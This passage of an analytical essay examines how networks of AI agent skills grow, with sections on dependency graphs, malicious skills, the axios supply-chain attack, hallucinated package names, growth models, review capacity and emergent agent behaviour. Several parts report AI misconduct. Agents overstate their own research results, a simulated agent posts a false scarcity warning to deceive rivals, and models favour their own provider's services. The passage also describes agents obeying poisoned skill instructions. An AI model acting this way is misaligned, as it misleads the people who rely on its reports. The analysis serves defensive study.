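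Most of these dependencies don't appear in a skill's own files. Among skills with dependencies, 22.4% gain packages only through other skills. Such hidden packages make up 72% of the npm packages in skills' dependency graphs and 73% of those from PyPI, the main Python registry. For example, 1,495 skills directly require `rimraf`, an npm package for deleting files, and another 5,160 inherit it.

Agents may add to the problem when they choose packages themselves. *Code That Works, Environments That Don't* (2026) found that unnecessary dependencies were widespread in code written by agents, and that the agents showed no awareness of the transitive dependencies their chosen packages brought in.

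### Skills that refer to each other

The river graph has no loops, because the skill requires the parser but the parser doesn't require the skill. However, among skills with dependencies, 30.4% have a loop somewhere in their graph.

For example, a skill for searching Microsoft Defender's security data leaves the general design of detection rules to a second skill, `detection-engineering`. That second skill and two others, one on threat hunting and one on another Microsoft security product, refer to each other. Jia and colleagues call such a group a *dependency cluster* and found one with 140 skills about keeping Bitcoin safe.

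Users and maintainers sometimes have to treat a cluster as a unit. Installing any member can bring in all the others, and someone who changes one member may have to check that the others still work with it. An unsafe instruction in one member can also reach every skill that depends on any part of the cluster.

These loops are probably less fragile than loops between programs. A reference from one skill to another may only mean "see also". If the second skill disappeared, the agent might do a slightly worse job but get no error. Counting references doesn't show which ones are real requirements.

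### Malicious skills

Jia and colleagues also searched the graphs for skills that security companies had publicly reported as malicious. They found 194 affected *root skills*, the skills where graphs start. Of these, 26 were affected only through their dependencies, so a reviewer who read just the root skill would have missed the problem.

The 194 known malicious skills were rare, at about one in 7,400 of all the skills in the study. But copies of a malicious skill can remain after someone reports the original. In one repository, the researchers found copies of `clawhub1`, a known malicious skill, which other skills could reach through their dependencies. They reported the copies to the developers.

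A second search looked for text patterns that could be dangerous, such as commands that download and run code from elsewhere. Depending on the pattern, 60–78% of the affected root skills had the pattern only through their dependencies. These results are much weaker evidence of harm, because a legitimate installer can match the same pattern.

### When a small decline causes a collapse

Economists have studied how dependencies between manufacturers can make a whole supply network fail. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (Elliott, Golub and Leduc, 2022) models a network in which each firm beyond the first layer needs *m* essential inputs and has *n* possible suppliers for each. Every link between a firm and a supplier works with probability *x*, independently of the others. A firm can produce only if, for each input, it has a working link to at least one supplier that can itself produce.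 Firms in the first layer need none of these inputs, so they can always produce.

Let *R* be the probability that a firm can produce. A given supplier delivers with probability *xR*, because the link has to work and the supplier has to be producing. All *n* suppliers of an input fail with probability (1 − *xR*)ⁿ, and the firm needs at least one to succeed for each of its *m* inputs. In a very deep network, a firm and its suppliers are in practically the same position, so *R* has to be the same for both:

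*R* = [1 − (1 − *xR*)ⁿ]ᵐ.

Zero always solves this equation. To see when there is also a positive solution for two inputs with two suppliers each, let *u* = *xR*. The equation then simplifies to

1 = *x* · *u*(2 − *u*)².

For *u* between 0 and 1, *u*(2 − *u*)² is largest at *u* = 2/3, where it equals 32/27. The equation therefore has a positive solution only if *x* is at least 27/32, or about 0.84. At that threshold, *R* is (2/3)/(27/32) = 64/81, or about 0.79. If the links become slightly less reliable, the share of firms that can produce drops from 79% to zero. This agrees with Elliott and colleagues' graph of the same case, which shows a jump from zero to over 70%.

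The full collapse appears only in deep networks. Applying the formula one layer at a time gives these results:

| Chance that a link works | Firms producing after 10 layers | In the limit of many layers |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 97% |
| 85% | 87% | 86% |
| 84% | 83% | 0% |
| 80% | 42% | 0% |

When each link works 80% of the time, production has almost disappeared by the 15th layer. At 84%, the same decline takes dozens of layers, so a shallow network could be past the threshold and still appear to work well.

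The sudden drop also requires more than one essential input. If each firm needs only one input and has two suppliers for it, *R* = (2*x* − 1)/*x*², which falls smoothly to zero as *x* falls to one half. The threshold is lower when each input has more suppliers and higher when each firm needs more essential inputs.

Elliott and colleagues then let firms pay to make their links more reliable. Under a range of conditions, the firms invest just enough to leave the network at the edge of the collapse, because each one ignores most of the benefit to firms further down the chain. A planner who counted everyone's benefit would never leave the network there. Someone who publishes a free skill has a similar incentive, since most of the benefit of keeping it reliable goes to strangers.

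### Why software is different

Software seems worse off than manufacturing in one respect, because a skill or program usually names one particular package for each job, which makes *n* equal to 1. If all 1,938 components of the Windows 95 skill were essential, and each was independently available 99.9% of the time, they would all be available at once only 14% of the time.

In practice, software avoids this because people can copy it. Unlike an aircraft maker with an engine, a programmer can keep a copy of a package and use it for years after the original disappears. If a team pins exact versions and stores them itself, *x* is close to 1 for those links, however unreliable the registry is.

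Outside services, the most common kind of dependency among skills, don't have this protection because someone else runs them. A skill that calls a remote river-data service, for example, can't continue until the service responds. A second service with the same data would help only if the skill or the agent knows how to switch to it.

The best-known case of a missing package is left-pad, a few lines of JavaScript that add characters to the start of a piece of text. In March 2016, its author, Azer Koçulu, removed it from npm after a dispute over the name of another package. New installations of many projects began to fail, including Babel, a popular programming tool that depended on left-pad only through other packages. Programs that already had a copy kept working. npm restored the package within hours and later made it harder to remove packages that others depend on.

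A bad version of an artifact can be worse than a missing one, because the artifacts that depend on it may seem to work while the fault spreads. This happened with axios, an npm package that programs use to send requests over the web. Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack* puts its downloads at over 100 million a week. An attacker took over the lead maintainer's account and published two malicious versions on 31 March 2026.

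*Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes the maintainer's timeline. The first malicious version appeared at 00:21 UTC, people outside the project detected the attack at around 01:00, and npm had removed both malicious versions by 03:15. At the usual rate, axios would have been downloaded about 1.7 million times in those three hours. Many of those downloads would have been older, safe versions, so the number of infected machines was probably much lower.

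The attack still reached a wide range of organisations. Trend Micro, a security company, saw activity consistent with it in government, finance, healthcare, manufacturing and several other sectors. Datadog, a software company, reports in *axios npm supply chain compromise* that the attack affected several components it maintains.

United Nations University's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon* told users to return to axios 1.14.0 or 0.30.3, the last safe releases. It also told them to replace their passwords and access keys, since reinstalling an old version doesn't recover anything already stolen. Projects that had pinned a safe version before the attack avoided the problem, but a pinned package also keeps its known flaws until someone updates it.

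In Jia and colleagues' data, 3,413 root skills depended on axios, 98% of them only through other dependencies. This suggests that most of these skills' users would have had trouble telling whether the attack could reach them. It doesn't mean that 3,413 skills installed a malicious version, because the researchers collected the skills two months after the attack. They also found that installation instructions often gave no version number, in which case an agent installs whatever version is current.

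### Many agents, one choice

People also often choose the same popular packages, but agents that share a model could do so even more, because they may make the same choice in thousands of unrelated projects.

Suppose 100 data services each need a parser, and each parser has a 1% chance of failing in a year. If all 100 services use the same parser, they have a 1% chance of all failing together. If they are split evenly among ten parsers, the chance that at least one parser fails is about 10%, but each failure affects only ten services. An average of one service fails per year in both cases, but sharing a single parser makes the worst case much worse.

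Popularity also has advantages to weigh against this risk. More people look at a widely used component, and one repair can help all its users. People noticed the axios attack within about 40 minutes, whereas a malicious version of an obscure parser could go unnoticed for months.

Some evidence suggests that a model's choices can be very uniform. Amplifying's *What Fable Actually Chooses* asked Claude Fable 5 to add common features to four new projects, in prompts that named no tools. Fable chose Stripe all 21 times it needed a payment service and GitHub Actions all 55 times it needed automatic building and testing. In eight of the 20 categories, however, no single answer was given even half the time. Claude Opus 4.8, a related model, chose the same tool as Fable for 80% of the prompts given to both.

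The most common answer was to use no outside tool. Fable wrote its own code in 21.4% of cases, compared with 11% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.5. This reduces dependence on shared packages, but it could also produce thousands of separate pieces of code with the same mistake. Each project would then need its own fix, whereas the maintainer of a shared package can publish one fix for all the projects that use it.

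A model may also favor services from the company that made it. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 20 tasks that each needed an outside service, such as translation or file storage. It measured how much more often a model picked services from its own provider, or a closely linked company, than three independent models picked those services. When asked for a single piece of code, Gemini 2.5 Flash picked Google's services 18.8 percentage points more often. When it worked as an agent and wrote a ten-file project, the difference was 39.2 points, the largest in the study.

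The agents' first choices often carried over to unrelated parts of a project. When Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Google service in the first file, Google accounted for 90.3% of the services in four later files that did different jobs. This could partly reflect a general preference for Google, and using one provider throughout is often convenient. But a general preference doesn't explain Qwen 3.6 Plus's results well, because it started with a service from Alibaba, its own provider, in only 4.5% of runs. In those runs, Alibaba's share in the later files was 77.8%.

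Evidence from real projects is more reassuring. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 pull requests by five coding agents. The agents used 3,988 different external packages, a much wider range than earlier studies found when models wrote code outside a project. Only 1.3% of the pull requests added a new dependency, and the agents specified a version for 75% of the dependencies they added.

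Most of these agents were working on projects where people had already made the main choices, while Amplifying and Catal's team let models choose freely. Shared choices are therefore likely to matter most in new projects, and agents are starting many more of those. The 75% figure also overstates the protection, because it includes version ranges. A project that accepts any axios release from 1.14.0 up to 2.0 would have accepted the malicious 1.14.1.

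### Packages that don't exist

Models sometimes name packages that nobody has published. Trying to install one usually fails. But anyone can register an unused name, and if an attacker has done so, the same command installs the attacker's code.

*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on about 40,000 programming questions each. Depending on the model, 3.6–5.0% of the packages named in the answers didn't exist. An earlier study of 2024 models found averages of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The one open model Churilov tested, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial ones.

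Small models still invent packages much more often than larger ones. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that a Qwen model with about 1.5 billion parameters invented 63.1% of the packages it recommended for Rust.

Different models can invent the same package name. In Churilov's test, all five models made up the same 104 names. More than half of these differed from a real package's name by a single character, and Churilov suggests the rest may be informal names the models learned from the same tutorials and forum posts. An attacker who registers one of these names could reach users of several companies' models.

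So far, few people seem to have registered these names. Of the 2,282 invented names, someone had registered 25 within about six months, at least one of them with malware. Churilov's list of shared names was accidentally public for most of that time, but those names were no more likely to be registered than the others. That comparison was small, though, and could have detected only a large effect. More worryingly, the models still suggested at least 23 names that had once belonged to malicious packages.

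Churilov tested models that answered from memory. An agent with access to the registry can check whether a package exists, which should prevent many of these mistakes. But when the name comes from a skill, the agent may trust the skill's instructions and skip the check.

In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, Eriksen describes a real case. In October 2025, someone added 47 skills written by a language model to a public GitHub repository. At least two of them told agents to run `react-codeshift`, a package that didn't exist. The model had apparently combined the names of two real packages, `jscodeshift` and `react-codemod`. People copied the skills, reorganised them and translated one into Japanese, and by January 2026 the invented name had spread to 237 repositories.

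Eriksen, a security researcher, then registered the name with an empty package to keep attackers from taking it. The package had an initial burst of about 74 downloads, which Eriksen attributes mostly to automatic scanners, and then continued to get one to four a day. Eriksen believes these later downloads came from agents following the skills. That is plausible, since downloads of a new package that nobody uses normally drop to zero, but download counts alone can't confirm it.

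The case also shows that checking whether a package exists is not enough. Before January, this check would have caught the mistake in all 237 repositories. After Eriksen registered the name, the check would have passed, as it would have if an attacker had registered it first. An agent would also need to check who published the package and whether it does what is described in the skill.

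## What could make the network grow, and what holds it back?

A network of machine-made artifacts can keep growing by itself only if its reproduction number is above one. Nobody has the records needed to measure it, but we can use a simple model to see what it depends on.

### An illustrative model

The model multiplies three quantities:

*R* = uses per artifact × chance that a use yields a new published artifact × chance that the new artifact passes its admission test.

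All the values here are invented. Suppose agents use each artifact 30 times, 4% of uses lead to a new published artifact, and 75% of those pass. Then *R* = 30 × 0.04 × 0.75 = 0.9. One artifact leads to 0.9 others on average, those lead to 0.81 more, and so on. The whole family, including the original, comes to

1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

If 5% of uses lead to a new artifact, *R* is 1.125 and the sum has no limit. Each generation is 12.5% larger than the last, so generation size doubles roughly every six generations. That takes about six weeks if a generation lasts a week, and about 18 months if it lasts three months.

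| Uses that yield a new artifact | Reproduction number | Average size of a family |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.675 | 3 |
| 4% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 4.4% | 0.99 | 100 |
| 5% | 1.125 | No limit |

When *R* is close to one, small changes in any of the three quantities greatly affect the network's growth, so even a good estimate of *R* might not be enough to determine whether the network can sustain itself.

A network can also look self-sustaining when it isn't. If people start 1,000 chains a month and each grows to 10 artifacts, nine out of ten new artifacts come from earlier ones. But production would still die out if people started no new chains.

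The limited number of uses holds back growth in the model, because artifacts can't multiply faster than the uses for them over the long run. Suppose *R* is 1.125 at 30 uses per artifact. If the number of artifacts doubles while total uses rise by only half, uses per artifact fall to 22.5. With the other two values fixed, *R* falls to 0.84, passing one at about 27 uses per artifact.

### More combinations than anyone can test

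Many new artifacts combine existing ones, as the river skill combined a parser with a guide. The economist Martin Weitzman built a theory of growth on such combinations. His *Recombinant Growth* (1998) compares the process to an agricultural research station that crosses plant varieties to breed better ones.

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of ideas. A stock of *n* ideas contains *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example in which 1% of pairs are useful. The 4,950 pairs yield 49 new ideas, bringing the stock to 149. The larger stock contains 6,076 untried pairs, which yield another 61 ideas. In this example, growth looks roughly exponential for five periods and then becomes much faster than exponential.

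The explosion happens only if someone tests every pair. Suppose researchers can test at most 10,000 pairs per period. They reach that limit in the third period, when there are 10,919 untested pairs among 210 ideas. From then on they find 100 new ideas per period, however many pairs remain untested. Weitzman's main conclusion is that growth is ultimately limited by people's ability to turn potential ideas into usable ones, since there will always be plenty of potential ideas.

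Agents could raise that limit because they can test combinations as well as propose them. Testing takes little effort when the test is exact, such as checking whether a parser reads a set of bulletins correctly. Finding out whether anybody needs the resulting service takes longer and usually involves people.

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) shows that the economy needn't grow explosively even if the number of combinations tested does. In its model, each idea is a recipe that includes or leaves out each available ingredient, so *N* ingredients allow 2ᴺ recipes. Each recipe's quality is a random draw, and only the best recipe found so far matters. If outstanding recipes are rare enough, the best one improves slowly.

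For example, if quality follows an exponential distribution, the best of 2ᴺ recipes improves roughly in proportion to *N*. Going from 20 ingredients to 40 raises the number of recipes from about a million to about a trillion, but the best recipe is only about twice as good. On the same assumption, a registry with a million times as many river skills might contain one twice as good as today's best.

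### The adjacent possible

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term *adjacent possible* for everything that is one step away from what already exists. A flood-alert service became part of it only once someone could read the river authority's bulletins.

Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study a formal version of the idea (TAP stands for "theory of the adjacent possible"). If *M*ₜ objects exist at step *t*, the number at the next step is

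*M*ₜ₊₁ = *M*ₜ(1 − *μ*) + Σ *α*ᵢ C(*M*ₜ, *i*),

where the sum runs from *i* = 2 to *M*ₜ. Here *μ* is the share of objects that disappear at each step, C(*M*ₜ, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* objects from those that exist, and *α*ᵢ is the share of those combinations that produce something new.

If every combination works and nothing disappears, two objects form one pair, for a total of three objects. Those three form three pairs and one triple, for a total of seven. The next two totals are 127 and about 10³⁸.

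A lower success rate delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it. Starting from two objects, the explosion comes after 85 steps if 1% of combinations work and after 7,800 steps if 0.01% do. The rate at which objects are lost matters only near a critical value, which is 0.5% per step when 1% of combinations work. At a loss rate of 0.49%, the explosion still comes, after 327 steps, but at a loss rate of 1% the objects die out. The equation allows almost no steady growth between these two outcomes.

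The equation has serious weaknesses as a forecast for artifacts. Cortês and colleagues describe it as a family of equations whose properties users can partly tune to fit the case, so a good fit to a rising curve is weak evidence for it. It also counts the same combinations again at every step. This matters little, because the corrected totals still grow extremely fast. In the simplest case they are 2, 3, 6, 59 and then about 6 × 10¹⁷.

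A bigger problem is that the equation doesn't limit how many combinations someone can try. Cortês and colleagues mention a version limited by the number of inventors, but leave it for later work. Weitzman thought this limit was decisive. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) describes related work in which ageing effects prevented the explosion in some cases. Skills also age as the tools they describe change.

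The equation is also hard to test before the event, because one variant begins with ordinary exponential growth and essentially no sign of what follows. Smooth growth in a registry would therefore not be evidence for or against the theory.

### A simulation with increasing returns

Qian and Liu (2025), in *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents*, simulated an economy based on Chinese data for 20 years and reported increasing returns when AI agents form a network. The population and total resources stay fixed, and the number of agents rises by five million each year. Qian and Liu multiply output by

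1 + *ηp*²,

where *p* is the number of agents divided by the number of people and *η* is 0.07. They take the square from Metcalfe's law, a rule of thumb that a network's value grows with the square of the number of its users.

The increasing returns are an assumption, not a finding. In the model, doubling the number of agents quadruples the network bonus, whatever the agents do. The value of *η* comes from research on LinkedIn, a network of people, and the starting number of agents is an estimate of how many Chinese people regularly used generative AI.

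The bonus is also small. It can't exceed 7% until agents outnumber people. In the simulation, it adds 0.15% to output in the first year and 0.40% in the twentieth, although the stated values would give about 0.3% and 0.7%. Working with AI raises output by 23.4% over the same period without any network effect.

Qian and Liu found larger gains when agents produce independently of people, but those gains depend on how productive they assume agents to be. They set human productivity from China's output in 2010, then credited AI agents with the part of its 2019 output that people and capital didn't account for. They therefore count a decade of better technology, education and management as the work of AI agents, although today's agents didn't exist until years later.

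Agents in the real network have to search for artifacts, risk choosing bad ones, and wait for reviews, none of which the simulation includes. There is at least some evidence on how much each of these slows the network.

### Computing capacity and cost

Kumari reports that GitHub added 4 million processor cores, 160 petabytes of fast storage and 50 terabits per second of network capacity in 2026. In October 2025 it had planned for ten times its capacity, but by February it had raised that to 30 times, according to Neowin's *GitHub pivots to ‘Availability First’ as AI agent surge triggers reliability crisis*. The strain caused a couple of major failures and several small outages.

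Adding hardware doesn't always let GitHub handle more agents. GitHub keeps copies of each repository on several file servers so that many users can read it at once, but each extra copy involved in saving a change can slow the save. Agents save their progress repeatedly, and sometimes thousands of them work in the same repository. GitHub is therefore redesigning its system to separate storage from processing and run more operations at the same time.

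Testing adds to the load. GitHub's service for automated tasks, such as tests, ran 3.26 billion times in September, more than four times as often as a year earlier. If each new artifact has to pass an admission test, computing costs rise with the number of attempts, including failed ones.

Limited capacity has caused outages on GitHub but has not stopped its growth so far. Monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August and 7.4 billion in September, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*. GitHub could not have more than doubled its monthly commits between August and September if it had run out of capacity.

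Cost hasn't stopped the heaviest users either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October, up 62% from September, at the list prices outside customers pay. That would come to $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. OpenAI runs its own models and presumably pays much less than list price. A volunteer who maintains a package could not afford nearly that much, so cost probably affects who takes part more than whether the network grows.

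Falling prices could reduce reuse, because a skill saves less when an agent can cheaply do the whole job from scratch. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI had agents rewrite parts of public packages instead of installing them, and Claude Fable 5 wrote its own code in about a fifth of Amplifying's test cases. If cheap agents cut uses per artifact from 30 to 20, *R* would fall from 1.125 to 0.75, even as total code output rose.

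### Human review

When changes arrive faster than people can review them, either a smaller share is accepted or the checks get weaker. Suppose a team can review 100 changes a week and accepts 75 of them. If agents start sending 400 a week of the same quality, the team can still accept only 75 with the same checks, or 19%. In the model, that drop alone would cut *R* from 1.125 to 0.28.

*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (Treude and Baltes, 2026) reviewed 50 announcements, policies and essays about how coding agents are changing collaboration. Lack of review capacity was the most common complaint, appearing in 35 of them. The Rust programming language project had 1,281 open pull requests. The analytics company Faros AI found that the median time in review was more than five times as long in the periods when its customers used AI most as in the periods when they used it least. The number of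 pull requests merged without any review rose by 31.3%.

Most of these documents come from vendors or people with strong opinions, so they don't show how common the problem is. Pull-request records can also make checking look weaker than it is. For example, developers using Delta, a tool from the code-editor company Zed, review changes while talking to an agent, and those reviews aren't recorded in a pull request.

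Restricting who can contribute was the most common response that projects had adopted. The terminal program Ghostty automatically closes pull requests from anyone a maintainer hasn't vouched for. The browser project Ladybird accepts code only from its own maintainers, and OpenAI takes no outside code for its Codex agent. According to Ghostty's policy, agents have removed the "natural effort-based backpressure" on poor contributions. Writing a change used to take enough work to discourage people who didn't care much about the result.

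These restrictions block the kind of link in the river example, where a stranger's agent added a guide to the parser's repository. The agent could still publish the guide separately, but users of the parser would be less likely to find it, and other agents might write guides of their own.

A more direct count suggests that the worst problems are concentrated in a few projects. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests whose title or label marked them as "slop" or something similar. After removing false matches, they found 1,786 in 76 projects, two of which accounted for 42% of the total. The monthly number rose from 62 in January to 342 in May, then stayed about level through July. Maintainers rarely merged these pull requests and usually closed them within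 three days.

This count is a minimum, because it leaves out bad pull requests that maintainers closed without labelling. Still, fewer than 1% of the projects had even one labelled case. Review may be a severe limit for some well-known projects and a mild one for most others.

Sorting agents' changes before a person reviews them could help the network grow. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 33,707 pull requests by agents and found that 28.3% merged instantly. Others took up maintainers' time with several rounds of comments, and agents often abandoned them when the feedback was subjective. A program that used simple features, such as file types and the size of the change, could predict which pull requests would take the most effort to review. The 20% it selected included 69% of the demanding ones.

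Agents can also do some of the reviewing. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects and found that developers adopted human reviewers' suggestions more often than agents'. The agent suggestions they did adopt tended to increase the code's length and complexity more than the human ones. Agent reviewers relieve some of the pressure on human reviewers, but they may add to the code that someone has to maintain. Models also tend to make the same mistakes, so a review by an agent is a weaker check than it appears.

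### Duplicated skills

A growing catalogue doesn't necessarily offer more to build on. *Agent Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026) covers 40,285 skills collected from the marketplace skills.sh in early February. Of these, 46.3% shared a name with at least one other listing, and a few names appeared more than 100 times.

Ling and colleagues treat skills with the same name as duplicates, but in Jia and colleagues' much larger collection, such skills nearly always had different contents. Many are probably competing versions of the same idea, which can be useful if one is clearly better. But they also divide users and feedback, and agents have more trouble choosing from a long list of similar skills.

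Authors also tend to publish what is easy to make. Software engineering accounts for 54.7% of the listings, while web search accounts for only 1.4%. Yet the average web-search skill had 1,268 installs, compared with about 150 for skills overall, so web search received about 12% of all installs. Ling and colleagues suggest that search skills are scarce because they need stable connections to outside services and constant maintenance. An agent can write another coding skill in minutes, but it would find it harder to keep a skill working over time.

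The marketplace grew from 2,179 skills to 40,285 in 20 days. The timing suggests that this growth followed public attention to the open-source agent OpenClaw, rather than feeding on itself as it would with a reproduction number above one. The busiest day was 25 January, with 8,857 new listings. OpenClaw gained over 10,000 GitHub stars (a kind of bookmark) that day and over 25,000 the next. New listings slowed as interest in OpenClaw faded.

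### Gatekeeping

Restricting how much each person can submit can also limit growth. arXiv, the main site where scientists in several fields post papers before publication, introduced such a limit on 1 October 2026. Like code, papers are artifacts that agents can read and increasingly help to write.

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) explains that arXiv's moderators used to rely on a practical limit to how fast people could write papers, and restricted the few who far exceeded it. AI has removed that limit. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, nearly twice as many as two years earlier. These led to almost 9,000 support requests, or about one for every four or five papers. Each person can now submit at most two papers a month, a rule Boboris calls a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation.

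According to The Insider, rejected papers count towards the limit of two, because moderators have to spend time on them too. An admission test alone would not limit attempts, since an author could keep sending bad papers until one got through.

The limit applies only to the person who uploads a paper, so large groups could get around it by taking turns uploading, as the blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out the next day. It also doesn't cap the number of people who submit, so the total number of papers could keep rising.

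How well such caps work depends on who causes the load. The Insider quotes Thomas Dietterich, the head of arXiv's editorial advisory council, as saying that a relatively small share of authors sends many low-quality papers. A cap suits that situation. It would do less on GitHub, where the pull requests that Raskin and colleagues found came from 1,074 authors, at least half of whom had sent only one. Even a limit of one pull request per author would have let 60% of the pull requests through.

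### Agents that improve agents

The strongest case for rapid growth is that agents could improve the models they run on. A better model could raise both the share of uses that lead to a new artifact and the share of new artifacts that pass, for every kind of artifact. This could push *R* above one even if nobody improved any skills.

Agents already do much of the work in AI research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research staff logged 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human labour. In June, agents had worked less than people in total. OpenAI estimates that from March to October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

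The length of software tasks that models can complete has also increased quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) cites METR's estimates that the length of tasks models can complete in half of their attempts rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours by May 2026.

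Inventing something new seems harder for agents than carrying out a defined task. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and that the models had never seen. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol's best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, and Claude Fable 5's achieved 2%, despite thousands of dollars' worth of experiments.

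The agents' own reports overstated these results, which would be a serious problem in a chain where the next agent relies on the report. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task. They already knew about the human method, so their results are weaker evidence of an ability to invent. The test was also based on a single method, so it can't show how agents would do on others.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a test with a similar outcome. Agents worked on two research questions whose answers human researchers had found but not yet published. The agents did all the engineering, but those researchers rejected both resulting papers. The agents spent less than half their budget, so a lack of computing power doesn't explain the failure.

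These findings are consistent if agents speed up some parts of research much more than others. At OpenAI, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 35% of those that involved launching one. They also did little high-level planning. Suppose agents make half of all research work ten times faster and leave the rest unchanged. Research then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the original time, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast. Even if the first half took no time at all, research would only be twice as fast. For a larger speedup, agents would have to take over the remaining work.

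In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, each record starts from the code behind earlier ones. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, four recent improvements came with help from AI systems. One of the deeper advances, a training method called Muon that people developed in 2024, cut the training time by 21%. The contest shows that agents can contribute to a chain of improvements, but a few AI-assisted records don't show that it would continue without people.

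In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam estimates that the loop in which AI improves AI would have to be about five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. If its strength works like a reproduction number, it is now between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.2, each improvement would lead to further improvements totaling a quarter of its size. These would help but would soon run out. The estimate rests on many assumptions, and Naam acknowledges that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

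## What behaviour appears that no one designed?

*Emergent behaviour* is a pattern in a group of agents that nobody instructed any of them to produce. The river chain would qualify, because nobody planned it as a whole. An emergent pattern may be useless or short-lived, and the group need not have a mind or goals of its own.

### Other explanations to rule out

Language models have read countless accounts of elections, markets and religions. If a group of them writes a constitution, the cause may be a phrase in a prompt rather than anything that happened between the agents. Researchers can test for the main alternatives:

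| Other explanation | Test |
|---|---|
| The agents are repeating training text | Rename things so that the situation looks unfamiliar |
| The prompt suggested the behaviour | Remove the suggestive wording and hide the purpose of the study |
| People are steering the agents | Check who controls them and when they act |
| Each agent would have done it alone | Cut the contact between agents |

Many reported effects fail such tests. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examined earlier simulations, in which researchers often asked agents directly about the behaviour under study. When agents didn't know the purpose of the study and their instructions were less controlling, effects such as herding and converging beliefs often vanished or reversed.

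Imitation is harder to rule out. One experiment found that groups of models settled on shared conventions, but critics objected that the models may have recognised the game from their training data and reproduced its known result. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) accepts that this is a real concern but argues that it doesn't rule out group dynamics. That seems right, because knowing that groups tend to agree on a name doesn't tell a model which name its own group will choose, although a preference shared by every copy of the model might.

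### Short lives and lasting notes

In *TerraLingua* (2026), researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin gave agents short lives and let them leave writing behind. Twenty agents start on a 50-by-50 grid. Each loses one unit of energy per step and regains energy by finding food. An agent dies when its energy runs out or after 100 steps, whichever comes first. It can spend energy to create a child, which inherits its personality settings with small random changes.

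An agent can also leave an artifact, a named piece of text, on its square. Agents that come to the square later can read, edit, take or destroy the artifact. Each agent has only a short memory, but an artifact can last for the whole run.

To trace artifacts across generations, the researchers had a language model compare each new artifact with the information its creator had at the time, including the creator's memory, surroundings and existing artifacts. The model recorded a link if the new artifact reused, changed or directly referred to an older one. The researchers kept links with a confidence score of at least 0.7. In one run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for joint projects, then to a protocol for sharing energy, and then to a master plan that also drew on separate maps of food.

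Most artifacts were greetings or simple notices, such as where to find food. Others were plans, such as dividing the grid into zones. Some were shared reference works, including a "collaboration wiki" that listed who had contributed what. The rarest kind were rules or claims of authority. In one run, an artifact at step 2,603 contained an order for all agents to report to a certain square. A manifesto for independence followed at step 2,707, and a new order at step 2,790. Every agent alive at the first order must have died before the manifesto appeared, so later agents were continuing the dispute.

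Artifacts sometimes had practical effects. One agent left path markers that others later used to find their way to food. Another posted a false warning that food was scarce in the south, and its recorded reasoning shows that it wanted to keep rivals away. But some of the more impressive artifacts described institutions that couldn't work. The text of an "Energy Sharing Hub" said it would transfer 10 units when activated, but artifacts are plain text and can't transfer anything.

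The researchers ran each version of the world five times. The most useful comparison is with the "inert" version, in which agents could write artifacts but never see them.

| Version | Average length of run, in steps | Artifacts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Inert artifacts | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| No suggested goals in the prompt | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Prompt encourages creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
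| Agents also see their last 20 steps | 755 | 2.8 |
| Last 20 steps and plentiful food | 419 | 3.7 |

When agents couldn't see artifacts, they shared less, divided labour less and split into more separate communities. The suggested goals were the same whether or not agents could see artifacts, so the wording of those goals can't explain the difference. But the populations that couldn't see artifacts lasted longest, perhaps because their agents had less to read.

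The evidence that culture accumulated is weaker than it first appears. The longest line of descent averaged 175 artifacts in the main version and 102 in the version with plentiful food, but the main runs lasted about four times as long. Per step, the longest lines grew more than twice as fast with plentiful food. Most artifacts also scored zero for novelty, and only 0.4% of those in the main version scored medium or high, so a line of 175 artifacts could consist mostly of near copies.

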